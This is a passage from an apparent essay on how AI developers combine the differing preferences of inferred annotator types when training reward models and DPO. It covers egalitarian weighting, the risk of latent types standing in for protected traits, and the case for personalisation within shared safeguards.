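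In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, training on unanimous choices raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. A more efficient method is to fit a reward model for each type, average their rewards, and use the result to relabel the data for DPO. Accurately inferred types would then be useful even to a developer who rejects max-min.

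### The egalitarian reply

An egalitarian can accept the proof that choices don't reveal how well off each type is and still reject the conclusion, because those differences in welfare could matter morally. In the college-advice example, low-income students lose far more than other users when the chatbot stops mentioning a grant. A developer could find that out by asking people how much a bad answer would hurt them, and use their answers to set the missing constants.

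Some worst-case rules don't need the constants. The proof covers only rules that score each response from the types' rewards for that response alone. Min-max regret also uses the reward of each type's own policy, so any constant added to a type's rewards cancels. It therefore passes the test that max-min fails, although it still relies on a common scale. Mukherjee and colleagues instead fix the constants by assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features. This makes max-min well defined, but the zero point comes from the assumption rather than from anything the annotators did.

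A weighted sum can also give priority to the worst off. In the example of X and Y, a developer who kept the weights of A and B in proportion would have to give type C, which is 20% of the population, more than 69% of the total weight to make Y win. Stating that weight shows how much priority choosing Y gives to type C. Shirali and colleagues describe the rule as a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. But someone has to identify the disadvantaged, and grouping people by similar choices doesn't show which of them are disadvantaged.

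### Groups with no name or spokesperson

Nations and many ethnic and religious groups have governments or organisations that can object to how a company treats them, but a latent type has none. Its members don't know they belong to it, have never met, and may be assigned to different types the next time the developer fits the model. The developer or a language model writes the description of what the type's members want, and no representative of the group can object if it is wrong. An and Du list as an open problem who should choose the weights in a learned voting rule, and how others could see and contest that choice.

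A type can also stand in for a protected trait. Suppose 60% of an ethnic minority belongs to type 2, compared with 15% of other users. If type 2 gets a worse model, members of the minority are four times as likely as other users to get it. A developer who never recorded ethnicity couldn't see this in the data. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, warns that preferences about communication style and content can reveal political views, health conditions and sexual orientation. Politics may be the most likely trait for a type to stand in for, because inferred groups have matched political groups most clearly, and mainly on political questions. A developer who served each type separately could unintentionally build a conservative chatbot and a liberal one.

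These are serious objections to letting inferred groups decide anything on their own, but fixed categories have a similar problem. In the example of two nations, a spokesperson for Q who reported the national average would support policy X, which gives Q 5.9 instead of 4.7. That spokesperson would be arguing against the interest of the 30% of Q's people who belong to type C and would be better off with Y. Inferring types could reveal this minority, which a national average would hide. The objection about contestability is stronger, because people can dispute what a government says about them much more easily than they can dispute a cluster they have never heard of.

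### Personalising instead of combining

Gârbacea argues that developers should stop combining preferences and adapt to each person. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, a single policy will disappoint one side, but two personalised policies need not disappoint either. On this view, personalisation improves service for people with minority tastes without making it worse for anyone else. Gârbacea also proposes letting users inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, which would weaken the objection about spokespeople.

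The main evidence cited that personalisation improves performance is a gain of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. That gain doesn't show that developers can infer people's standards from a few choices between responses, which has proved difficult on real preference data. Personalisation may also serve some people worse, because a model fitted to one person's few choices can predict that person's other choices less accurately than a model fitted to everyone's choices.

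Gârbacea also responds to the objection that society needs shared standards for chatbots by limiting what may vary. Under this proposal, tone, length and technical depth can adapt to the user, but value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm to others should be the same for everyone. Personalised systems could still manipulate people or keep showing them what they already believe, so the proposal includes exposure to diverse views.

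Even so, a personalised system has to combine preferences in at least two places. A new user needs a default policy, and the developer has to choose whose preferences it reflects. The limits also apply to everyone, including people who disagree about which topics are value-laden and what counts as harm.
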